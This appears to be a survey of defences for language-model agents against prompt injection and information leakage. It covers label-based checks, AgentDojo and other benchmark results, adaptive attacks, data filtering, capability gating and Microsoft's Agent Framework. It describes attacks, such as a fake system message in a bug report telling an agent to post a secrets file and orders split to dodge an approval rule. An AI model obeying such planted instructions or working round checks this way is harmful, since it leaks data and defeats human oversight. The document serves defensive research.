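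The zeros in the table also depend on what counts as an attack. With policies on, AgentDojo still recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected all three after review. Across all planners, they excluded attempts that the policy had blocked but the benchmark had still counted, and actions that the policy allows, such as adding a calendar entry with no other participants. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent says, such as one that makes it tell the user that some place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't try to prevent these attacks, though the reply is still labelled untrusted and an application could show that label to the user.

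### CaMeL and Progent

In results reported in 2025, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that the test used OpenAI's o3 model and that CaMeL needed nearly three times as many input and output tokens. CaMeL's loss was seven percentage points and FIDES's loss with o1 was 23, but the two tests used different models and policies, so they don't show which design is better.

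Progent, also from 2025, doesn't use labels. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, which a language model writes for the task and may update as the agent works. It is a useful comparison because its final check is as deterministic as a label check. Progent reports a reduction in attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three environments, leaving out travel, and ran everything three times. Besides the standard attack, they wrote an adaptive one, designed with knowledge of the defence. It presents the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, in the hope that the model writing the rules will permit it.

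| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

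The workspace row is not useful for the comparison because the undefended agent resisted every attack there. In the run that the researchers examined, the model read the planted instruction in the calendar but ignored it and answered the user's question. They suggest that small models tend to stay with the question on tasks that only involve reading, whereas in banking and Slack the agent is already taking actions, so an attack can more easily add another.

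### Fixed attack sets

Narisetty and colleagues mainly argue that a benchmark like AgentDojo measures resistance to a known list of attacks, and that readers mistake this for resistance to attackers. The attacks predate the defence, so none of them exploits its particular weaknesses.

Earlier defences against prompt injection either train the model to ignore planted instructions or filter its inputs. Papers on most of them reported attack success rates near zero. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences with methods adapted to each one, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

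Tests that allow an attacker only one attempt also understate the risk. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

This history doesn't show that label checks will fail in the same way. Rewording an attack can get it past a filter, but a label check ignores the wording. An attacker must instead exploit data with a wrong label, talk a person into an endorsement, use a side channel, or cause a harmful result that the policy permits. AgentDojo was not designed to explore these routes. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that would cover the first three, with an attacker who knows the policy, and would count how often the agent asks a person for endorsement.

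The paper's own experiment is a small step in that direction, and the paper acknowledges its limits. It covers one defence, one weak model and one attack template. The disguise may have failed because it also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey. The experiment did not include attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only permitted actions. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. The Progent paper had already tested adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

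### Counting human approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* objects to the usual way of reporting the cost of label checks. When FIDES completes 50% of tasks and an undefended agent 84%, the first figure allows no human help. The second is for an agent that nobody would trust with payments unless a person approved each one. The study therefore counts approvals. Let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in task i that break the policy and so need a person's approval. For n tasks, the completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

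TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes entirely on its own. The study compares four agents on AgentDojo. The plain agent asks for approval before every consequential call, and the other three ask only when a label check fails. Prudentia, the study's own design, extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies in advance. These are the results with GPT-5:

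| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none (TCR@0) | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Plain agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels save work because they identify the calls that don't need a person's approval. Planning with the labels in view saves much more, but only if the model is good enough. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%), needed three times as many approvals, and cost roughly twice as much to run.

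The study ran no attacks on AgentDojo. It treats attack success as zero by design because it assumes the person refuses every harmful call. That assumption is optimistic, given the study's own discussion of confirmation fatigue.

They did run attacks on a second benchmark, WASP, in which an agent uses imitation GitLab and Reddit websites. Across four models, attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. None diverted Prudentia, and it never needed an approval. But the user tasks in WASP consist of posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the result confirms that hiding untrusted text works when the agent doesn't need that text to decide what to do.

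### Attacks that wait for a later request

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test whether an attack survives in memory. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker even if the agent follows the user's instructions exactly.

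To test such cases, the paper introduces AgentDojo-MQ, which turns AgentDojo tasks into sequences of requests that reuse earlier results. SPA writes a complete plan for each request, checks the labels at every step and refuses the whole plan if any step breaks the policy. Label checks cut the success rate of the Tool Knowledge attack to 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ. They also lowered task completion without attacks. On AgentDojo the agent finished 29.0% of tasks with label checks and 53.0% without them, and on AgentDojo-MQ the figures were 35.3% and 62.5%. When a later request needed a result stored in memory, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them.

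SPA loses nearly half of its completed tasks, mainly because it checks the arguments of a call as well as the decision to make it. FIDES can check both, but in the tests by Costa and colleagues the rule for payments checked only the decision, so a trusted planner could pass a hidden account number from the invoice to the payment tool and the payment would go through. SPA would reject the plan if the payment tool required trusted inputs. The two systems may therefore differ in completed tasks partly because they protect different things, and two systems can provide quite different levels of security even when tests record no successful attacks on either.

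### A proof in place of a score

Conflux, which requires everyone who influenced an action to have permission for it, has no comparable score. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo only in tasks that read data, and they say these runs are not evidence about harmful actions. An agent that attempts no action with outside effects records no violations, regardless of its defence.

Instead, they prove that no action exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, provided that five assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the system records the source of every input that influenced the model or the action. The proof holds for any model, however badly it behaves, and no benchmark can establish such a guarantee. It doesn't show that a given program satisfies the assumptions, or that the agent can still complete its tasks.

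Their analysis helps explain why planning around labels is useful. Under their rule, reading something from one more person can reduce what the agent may do next but never expand it. Suppose Ana may perform only one action and Bo only a different one, and each action needs only that person's document. An agent that reads both documents first may perform neither action. If it reads Ana's document, performs her action and only then reads Bo's, it may perform both. The order matters because the rule limits what the agent may do after each reading. It would not matter for a limit on what the agent may learn, since the agent ends up having read both documents either way.

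### Measuring what the model has read

AgentDojo scores the actions an agent takes, including any data it sends out, so an agent could pass every attack test after reading everything that a knowledge limit forbids. In the FIDES results, for example, the Basic planner puts all tool output into its context, while Variable Passing hides every untrusted field, yet both block all attacks when policies are on.

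Whether an agent completes a task is also poor evidence of whether the model read the relevant text. In the password-change task mentioned earlier, FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the planner judged a transaction suspicious by its large amount, changed the password and got credit for the task. Variable Passing likewise picked the right hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews.

A test of a knowledge limit has to record what reaches the model and what the model can work out from it. For the materials firm's alloy assistant, it could work like this:

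1. Before each run, draw the order limit in the purchase guide at random from sixteen values, so that the model can't know it from training. Put a unique random string in every restricted document.
2. Give the assistant ordinary alloy tasks, with the guide within reach of its search tool.
3. Save every prompt sent to a model without clearance, including those sent to quarantined models and sub-agents, and search them for the strings and for any passage from the guide.
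4. After the run, ask a copy of the assistant, with the same context and memory but no tools, what the order limit is.

The search finds text that the program passed on directly. The question can also detect knowledge that arrived indirectly, through a paraphrase, an error message or a set of invoices. If p is the share of correct answers over many runs, then p − 1/16 measures how much the assistant improves on a blind guess. A score near zero doesn't prove that the assistant learned nothing, because a model may fail to use what it has read or decline to say it. The tester should therefore also change only the restricted data and compare the resulting prompts, as the definition of noninterference requires.

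An adaptive version would use the planner as the attacker and tell it to find out the order limit by any means its tools allow, such as asking repeated questions, provoking errors and starting sub-agents.

The test also needs to measure usefulness, since an agent that withholds everything would otherwise pass. It could measure how many of the alloy tasks the agent completes and what share of unrestricted documents the system wrongly keeps from the model. In this example, the public web page on alloys should reach the assistant every time.

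## Experiments on keeping information from a model

Some experiments test more directly than AgentDojo whether anyone can keep information from a model. Some limit the text that enters the context, some limit what the weights can do, and others check what the model says or sends. Only those that limit the context test an ingress check, which is a check made before data reach the model. Experiments on the weights are still relevant because they indicate whether a model that never learned a subject in training needs an ingress check.

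### Removing personal data before the model reads them

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that holds a user's personal data and answers questions from an outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. They invented 20 users with 26 data fields each, including age, allergies, mental health and religious beliefs. They wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table and visiting a social worker, and generated labels for which fields were appropriate to share in each task.

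In the plain version of the assistant, the whole profile is in the prompt and the model decides what to reveal. With Gemini Ultra as the model, this version protected 94% of the private data. The experiment also tested an attack in which the outside party invents a situation that would justify disclosure, such as aliens who have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the user reveals their age. A single question of this kind reduced protection to 45%.

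AirGapAgent splits the work between two models. Before the conversation starts, the first model, a minimiser M, reads the task t and the full profile U and selects the fields that the task needs. The second model talks to the outside party and receives only this selection, M(t, U). M never sees the outside party's questions, so an attacker can't change the selection by inventing a story. If the outside party, such as a doctor, later needs something that M left out, the agent has to ask the user. AirGapAgent protected 97% of the private data, and the attack had no effect.

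These scores measure whether a model disclosed private data, so the plain assistant could score 94% even with every private field in its context. AirGapAgent's score also gives a lower bound on how much private data its second model received, because that model could reveal only what the minimiser had let through. Unless the model guessed, the minimiser let through at least 3% of the private data, and it may have let through more that the model did not reveal.

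The minimiser is a language model that reads the whole profile, so it would need clearance H. If the data were in named fields, a firm could avoid this by having a model choose fields after seeing only their names, and a program copy the values. The experiment did not include emails or manuals, which have no such fields.

AirGapAgent gives the model whatever the task needs, which is a bigger problem for the materials firm. If an engineer asked the alloy assistant to order titanium, a good minimiser would probably let the purchase guide through, since ordering requires it, but a clearance has to withhold the guide even when it would help.

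*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* lists later work on data minimisation. AgentDAM measures whether agents use only the data they need when carrying out tasks on websites. GUIGuard and TRAP are ingress measures because they protect sensitive parts of a screen or record before the agent receives them, but each depends on a particular way of representing the data.

### Keeping benchmark answers out of search results

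When an agent takes a test, the restricted text may be on the open web. Wang and colleagues, whose medical tests came up earlier, distinguish three things that a search agent may find:

- **Benchmark metadata.** A search result's address contains the name of the benchmark or the number of a question. The agent has not opened the page yet, so a program can still remove the result.
- **Question context.** The agent finds the article or passage from which someone wrote the question.
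- **An explicit answer.** The agent finds the answer itself and only has to copy it.

Searching pages for benchmark names and the wording of each question would catch many that contain metadata or answers. A question's source article is harder to catch, because it may be an ordinary medical paper that never mentions the benchmark. Its label also has to change with the question, since the article is restricted only for that question and may be legitimate reading for the next.

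The MedMCQA scores reported earlier come from different questions, so they don't measure how far scores would fall if a program blocked the pages. Measuring that requires giving the agent the same questions with the pages, without them, and without any search tool.

### Filtering the training data

Blocking a page achieves little if the model already knows what is on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore removed a subject from the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some with and some without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

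The filter first searched documents for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A small classifier then determined which documents with two or more of these terms to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

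The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are related to dangerous ones. A model can score 46% without knowing the facts by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each option separately, so that the model couldn't compare them.

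In the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of performance in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The researchers then gave the models the missing facts. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and asked the models each question with and without the abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract in the context, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well.

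A model with a search tool can look up information that was filtered out of its training data, so its tool outputs still need labels. Since labels don't affect what a model learned in training, a firm that wants to limit what its assistant knows needs both filtering and labels.

The questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract. They test only whether a model can find a fact in a paragraph, so they don't show whether it could carry out a long task in a subject it has just read about. A filtered model might answer questions about the purchase guide correctly and still plan a purchase badly. But the firm wrote the guide for people who don't know the procedure, so it shouldn't count on the model planning badly.

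O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. These models resisted answering even with the abstract in the context. Of these methods, circuit breaking comes closest to stopping a model from using what it reads. But when the researchers used circuit breaking without filtering, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. None of the defences held when the researchers both trained a model further on the subject and gave it the abstract.

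In another attempt, training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. Testers who see a model's score rise should therefore check whether it has learned the facts or only become better at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues note that search tools matter less if the worry is misuse by people, because someone who can search the web doesn't need the model to do it. This doesn't help the materials firm, which worries about what the assistant itself finds out. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in databases and let a filtered model use them only when it works for trusted users. That would be an ingress check, but permission would depend on the user, and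 the firm wants it to depend on the model.

The firm would also find it harder to filter out text about purchasing than text about virology. Words such as "order", "limit" and "signature" appear in all kinds of text, so a blocklist would catch far too much unrelated material.

### Restricting parts of the weights

Filtering leaves every user with the same ignorant model. If the firm wanted one model for alloys and another for purchasing, someone would have to train both. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose restricting a single set of weights while the model is in use. They approximate a matrix W inside the model by a sum of r terms and train the model to work with only the first g:

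W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g.

Here each bᵢ is a column and each aᵢ is a row. Lowering g reduces what the model can compute, and the provider can raise g again for the next request. In a model with half a billion parameters, lowering g in selected places reduced accuracy in chemistry but largely preserved it in other subjects. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further training may recover the suppressed abilities.

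In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) examined the effect of combining such restrictions. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with 84 places to set a restriction and ten levels at each, and a profile assigns a level to every place. The profiles form a lattice in which higher profiles give more access. A user under two profiles gets the lower of the two levels at each place.

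They searched for profiles that would lower the model's scores in the three subjects of WMDP (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) but leave other knowledge intact. They used half the questions for the search and measured the chosen profiles once on the other half. The second measurement mattered because the chemistry profile lowered chemistry scores by 16.0 percentage points on the first half but only 5.3 on the second.

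The table gives the accuracy lost on the second half, in percentage points. A negative number is a gain. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and is shown here relative to the unrestricted model.

| Profile | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related college subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
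| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

The restrictions mostly held when profiles were combined. On the held-out questions, combining profiles never restored more than 2.4 points of what one of them had removed, and on average it removed more. But combining profiles could reduce the model's usefulness far more than any one of them did. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single profile changed the score in distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17.

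Vanagas and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose the model scores the right answer above the wrong one by a margin m, and each of two profiles reduces that margin by θ, where m/2 < θ < m. With either profile alone, the margin is m − θ, which is still positive, so the answer stays right. With both, the margin is m − 2θ, which is negative, so the answer becomes wrong. Withholding documents can have the same effect. If either of two handbooks is enough for a task, withholding one does no harm, but withholding both makes the task impossible.

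The profiles also removed very little. On the held-out questions, the unrestricted model scored 40.1 points above chance in biology, and the biology profile removed only 3.8 of those points. The profiles were not specific to their subjects either. The cybersecurity profile lowered scores in biology and chemistry but slightly raised them in cybersecurity. A clearance for the alloy assistant would have to be far stricter and more precise.

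The researchers also hoped that combining profiles would reveal knowledge that a profile hides without removing it, because they expected hidden knowledge to reappear when they added another restriction. The correlation was 0.88 on the questions used for the search, but −0.39 and not statistically significant on the held-out questions, so they reported that the method failed. Their questions came without documents, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a restricted model could find the answer in a page it had just read.

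### Checking what the model sends

FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, enforces the three-class lattice described earlier. A program intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read protected records and the owner has not approved the recipient, the program sends the records and the proposed message to a separate model call, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. The separate call does not receive the agent's conversation, where the recipient may have given a misleading reason for the request.

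The researchers tested FlowSeal against attacks that contain no planted instructions. In one, an outsider shares a page with true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the outsider can infer that the remaining statements are true. The table compares FlowSeal with a long prompt that tells the agent to verify identity and consent before sharing. It gives the share of sensitive items leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times.

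| Attack | Prompt-based defence | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask the agent to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask for a harmless email reply and put the real request on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the prompt-based defence. Both its security and its usefulness depend on the separate model call, which decides whether to allow the messages that the lattice flags. With a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient in place of this call, leaks in the shared-page attack stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed every message, the agent completed 79.4% of harmless tasks and leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

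The paper proves that no protected record reaches an unapproved recipient unless this model makes a mistake. Its main weakness is paraphrase. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack got no items past FlowSeal and 34.7% past an existing defence, but the trial counted only facts that appeared word for word. FlowSeal can also withhold too much. It delivered only 32.7% of the records the owner was willing to share, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

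The agent has already read the records when the check runs, so it can act on what it knows. At the materials firm, the alloy assistant could read in the purchase guide that orders above €5,000 need a director's signature, then place two orders for €4,900 each. Neither order includes the rule, so the check might well allow both. The model that performs the check would also need clearance H, like AirGapAgent's minimiser.

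### Training a model to respect permissions

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the answering model to check permissions itself. The prompt contains permission labels for the user and for any documents or tools. Before it answers, the model writes down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user holds and whether they match. If they don't match, it refuses.

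The researchers trained three open-weight models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. When the user had permission, the models scored 83% to 86% on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, compared with 87% to 90% after ordinary training on the task. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they lost between 3 and 10 points. When the user lacked permission, the models refused nearly every request. Prompts written to get around this restriction succeeded less than 1% of the time in most settings, but up to 9% of the time against the smallest model when the user had no permissions at all.

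A model that refuses to reveal information still has it. The restricted passage remains in the context, and the facts from training remain in the weights. The permissions belong to the user, so the same model will answer the next user who has them. The alloy assistant could refuse to quote the purchase guide and still act on it.

Li and colleagues also inserted false statements into the model's written reasoning. When they inserted the conclusion that a permitted user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The model's answer therefore depends on its written conclusion, and falsely concluding that a user has permission might make it give restricted answers just as reliably.

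### Filtering documents by title

In the same study, Li and colleagues compare their own method with others, one of which comes closest to testing a clearance on a model's context. They used document titles as permission labels, 100 in SQuAD and 1,234 in a set of questions about COVID-19 research. A filter gave the model passages only from documents the user was authorised to see, and gave it none if the user had no permissions.

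They criticise the filter because the model rarely refused to answer users without permission, but this is not a fault when the aim is to limit what a model may learn. A model that never received the passage has nothing from it to withhold, and any correct answers must come from training or guesswork. On SQuAD, two of the three filtered models scored exactly the same as the original models, 31.95% and 29.10%, so they seem to have lacked the extra training that the other methods received. This probably also contributed to the filter's low accuracy for permitted users.

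The test used fixed passages with known titles, and the permissions depended on the user. None of these experiments enforces a subject-matter clearance on the context of a working agent, which has to handle unfamiliar pages that nobody has labelled.

The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built could supply the missing labels, since it sorts documents by subject and takes little compute to run. But mistakes would matter more for tool outputs than for training data, because a single missed page in the context can give a model the answer, while the model may learn little from a few missed documents among hundreds of millions in training.

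## How released software sets and enforces labels

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced the feature as experimental, and in June it worked only in Python. Microsoft and GitHub also built prototypes for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, and for the GitHub MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. All of this software checks labels before a tool call runs, but none of it compares a document's label with a clearance before the model reads the document.

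### Labels and settings in Agent Framework

In Agent Framework, a piece of content can be `trusted` or `untrusted`. It can also be `public`, `private` or `user_identity`, the highest level, which covers passwords and personal details. When an agent combines content, the framework takes the more restrictive value on each scale, which is the join. It keeps a running label for the context in the same way. Microsoft documents these settings, among others:

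| Setting | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `accepts_untrusted: False` | One tool | Refuses the call if the context is untrusted |
| `max_allowed_confidentiality` | One tool | Refuses the call if the context is more confidential than the stated level |
| `source_integrity` | One tool | Sets the integrity of any output that has no label of its own |
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | Whole agent, on by default | Replaces untrusted output with the name of a variable |
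| `approval_on_violation` | Whole agent, off by default | Asks a person instead of refusing |

The second setting puts a fixed ceiling on confidentiality, as a clearance does, but it checks what the context already contains rather than what the tool is about to return. Suppose the materials firm set the ceiling to `public` on the tool that reads its internal documents. The alloy assistant's first call would pass because its context would still be public, and that call could bring in the purchase guide. The context would then be private, so the framework would refuse the next call, even if the assistant needed only the alloy table.

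### The issue-triage example

Microsoft demonstrates the settings with an agent that sorts bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post public comments. The file-writing tool doesn't run if the context is untrusted, and the commenting tool runs only if the context is public.

An attacker files a report about a failed build on macOS. Below it is a paragraph posing as a system message, which tells the agent to read `.env`, a file of secrets, and post the contents as a comment. The example turns automatic hiding off, so the model reads the whole report and may believe it. With `private` written as H, the run goes as follows:

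| Attempted step | Decision | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Allow | (U, L) |
| Read `.env` | Allow | (U, H) |
| Post the contents as a public comment | Ask the user for approval | (U, H) |

The secrets become public only if the user approves the comment, but the model has had them since the second step. To limit what the model may learn, the software would have to put the file's text in a variable at that step, before the next prompt.

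The example also shows that a developer has to set the integrity and confidentiality protections separately. Its comment tool has only a confidentiality limit, so an attacker could get the agent to post a misleading comment that contains nothing private. The announcement nevertheless claims that the agent can't post a comment while untrusted content is in scope.

Once the context is labeled (U, H), it keeps that label for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the content that caused it. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious. One remedy it is considering is to relax labels when the framework condenses a long context. This could be reasonable for integrity labels if the condensed version leaves out the attacker's text. It would be risky for labels that limit what the model may know, because a good summary of the purchase guide still contains the approval rule.

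### What automatic hiding leaves visible

When automatic hiding is on, the attacker's report is stored in a variable, as in the original FIDES design. The main model can query a quarantined model about the report or open the variable with `inspect_variable`, the counterpart of `inspect` in FIDES.

Microsoft describes automatic hiding only for untrusted content. The `.env` file and the purchase guide are both labeled (T, H), so their text would enter the context even with hiding on. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested had the same gap.

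The quarantined model doesn't close this gap. Microsoft presents it as a way for the main model to work from a summary instead of the original. That helps against injection, because the summary may omit the attacker's instructions. But a summary of the purchase guide would reveal to the alloy assistant what the firm wants to withhold. The documentation specifies that the quarantined model's answer is untrusted but not how confidential it is, so a firm would have to test whether the answer keeps the source's confidentiality label.

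The framework always allows `inspect_variable` and logs its use. The firm could learn from the log that the assistant had opened the guide, but only afterward.

The clearance checks described earlier for HIDE and `inspect` would fit in the code that hides untrusted text, because that code already runs between the tool and the context.

### Repository labels

The GitHub MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories (U, L) and those from private repositories (T, H). It never gives a single result the label (T, L) or (U, H).

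This works well against the attack Microsoft wants to stop, where a public issue tricks an agent into publishing private code. The agent's context becomes (U, H) only when it has read from both public and private repositories, and a policy then stops it from posting publicly. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can finish its task without asking anyone.

For reading, however, the Biba and Bell-LaPadula rules disagree only on these two labels. Biba's rule lets a trusted planner read everything in a private repository and nothing in a public one. The Bell-LaPadula rule does the opposite for a planner with clearance L, so if a firm applied both rules, a trusted planner with that clearance could read neither kind of repository.

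A firm that enforced only the clearance would still have trouble, because the labels don't depend on subject. Suppose the materials firm keeps its documents on GitHub:

| Document | Repository | GitHub's label | Label the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated alloy table | Private | (T, H) | (T, L) |
| The firm's guide to purchase approval | Private | (T, H) | (T, H) |
| A stranger's notes on alloys | Public | (U, L) | (U, L) |
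| A stranger's notes on export licences | Public | (U, L) | (U, H) |

With clearance L, the assistant would not receive the alloy table it needs but would receive the notes on export licences. No clearance can fix this, because the alloy table and the purchase guide have identical labels.

The shortcut can also get integrity wrong. If an employee copies a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, any instructions hidden in the email are labeled trusted. The sample code for Agent Framework instead marks every issue as untrusted, because the firm doesn't control the authors, and uses the repository only to set confidentiality. The same private issue is therefore labeled (T, H) on GitHub's server and (U, H) in the sample code.

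### A sending policy based on trust

Microsoft gives a sample policy for an agent that posts messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. The policy applies three rules in order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, allow it if every member of the channel may read the content.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.

Under the first rule, a form of robust declassification, the agent may share confidential text as long as no outsider could have prompted it to. The comment tool in the triage example is stricter. It would not publish a private file even if the user had asked and the agent had read nothing untrusted.

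The Teams policy can let information reach an agent that isn't allowed to learn it. Suppose the firm's purchasing assistant reads the guide and posts a summary to a channel that the alloy assistant reads. The purchasing assistant's context is trusted, so the first rule allows the message without checking who is in the channel. Putting the second rule first might not help. If the alloy assistant uses an engineer's account, the policy checks only the engineer's access, and the engineer may read the guide.

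Trust would work even less well as a condition for what the model itself may read. If a rule let the alloy assistant read any document while its context was trusted, the assistant could open the purchase guide at the start of a task. The guide is trusted too, so the context would stay trusted and the assistant could open every other restricted document the firm wrote. It would lose this access only after opening the public web page on alloys, so whether it learned the approval procedure would depend on the order in which it read the documents.

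### Defaults for unlabelled data

Developers will forget to label some tools, so the default label matters. When Microsoft released the feature in May, it wrote that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public, and asked whether developers would prefer a stricter default. Microsoft's June documentation treats output from unlabelled tools as untrusted and public by default. Other unlabelled content still counts as trusted and public.

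| Default label | Biba's read rule, trusted planner | Bell-LaPadula read rule, clearance L |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public (May) | Read | Read |
| Untrusted and public (June) | Refuse | Read |

The new default fails closed for integrity, meaning that a mistake leads to too much protection rather than too little. Although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed, it still fails open for confidentiality because it treats unlabelled documents as public.

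The documentation describes another fallback, in which a tool's output gets the combined label of its inputs. This makes sense for a tool that summarises or translates text. But if the assistant sent the harmless query "titanium suppliers" to an unlabelled search tool, the results would be labelled public under this rule too, whatever they contained.

Under the new default, the framework treats an unlabelled purchase guide as untrusted, and automatic hiding keeps it from the main model. But if a developer correctly labels the guide as trusted and private, the framework puts it in the context, which gives the assistant knowledge that the firm wants to keep from it.

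A developer can change the default confidentiality to private. In the released software, this would only restrict what the agent can send after reading an unlabelled document. With an added clearance check, the same setting would withhold every unlabelled document, including most of the public web.

### Labelling by origin or by content

Integrity depends on where data comes from, so a developer can declare once that everything a web search returns is untrusted. The sample code for reading issues also uses origin to set confidentiality, checking only whether the repository is public.

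Microsoft suggests that software could similarly infer labels for existing MCP tools, marking data from tools that connect to the open internet as untrusted and data from tools that require a login as private. These labels would again suit preventing leaks better than limiting what the model knows. The forum post on export licences would be public because it requires no login, while the alloy table on the firm's server would be private.

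Labels based on subject require a person or a program to judge the content. This is easy for a folder that holds only purchasing manuals, but harder for mixed documents. Agent Framework can label each item in a list separately, and the MCP prototypes can label individual fields of a structured result. In a customer record, for example, the company name could be labeled public and the bank account number private.

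A web page usually arrives as one long piece of text. In the triage example, the real bug report and the false system message get the same label because they arrive together. The titanium page that mentions an export licence would also get a single label. Even if a program labelled each passage separately, a passage that refers to "the licence described above" would reveal part of what the program had hidden.

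A language model could do the labelling. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested this on 80 tools from a security benchmark. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently read the description of each tool and labelled five properties. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

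κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of tools on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the labellers agree on every tool and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Property | What the labeller had to judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the tool acts on local, external or physical things | 1.00 |
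| Integrity | Whether its output could contain malicious text | 0.92 |
| Action | Whether it reads, writes or executes | 0.89 |
| Privacy | Whether its output could contain personal data | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | How much harm its use could do | 0.77 |

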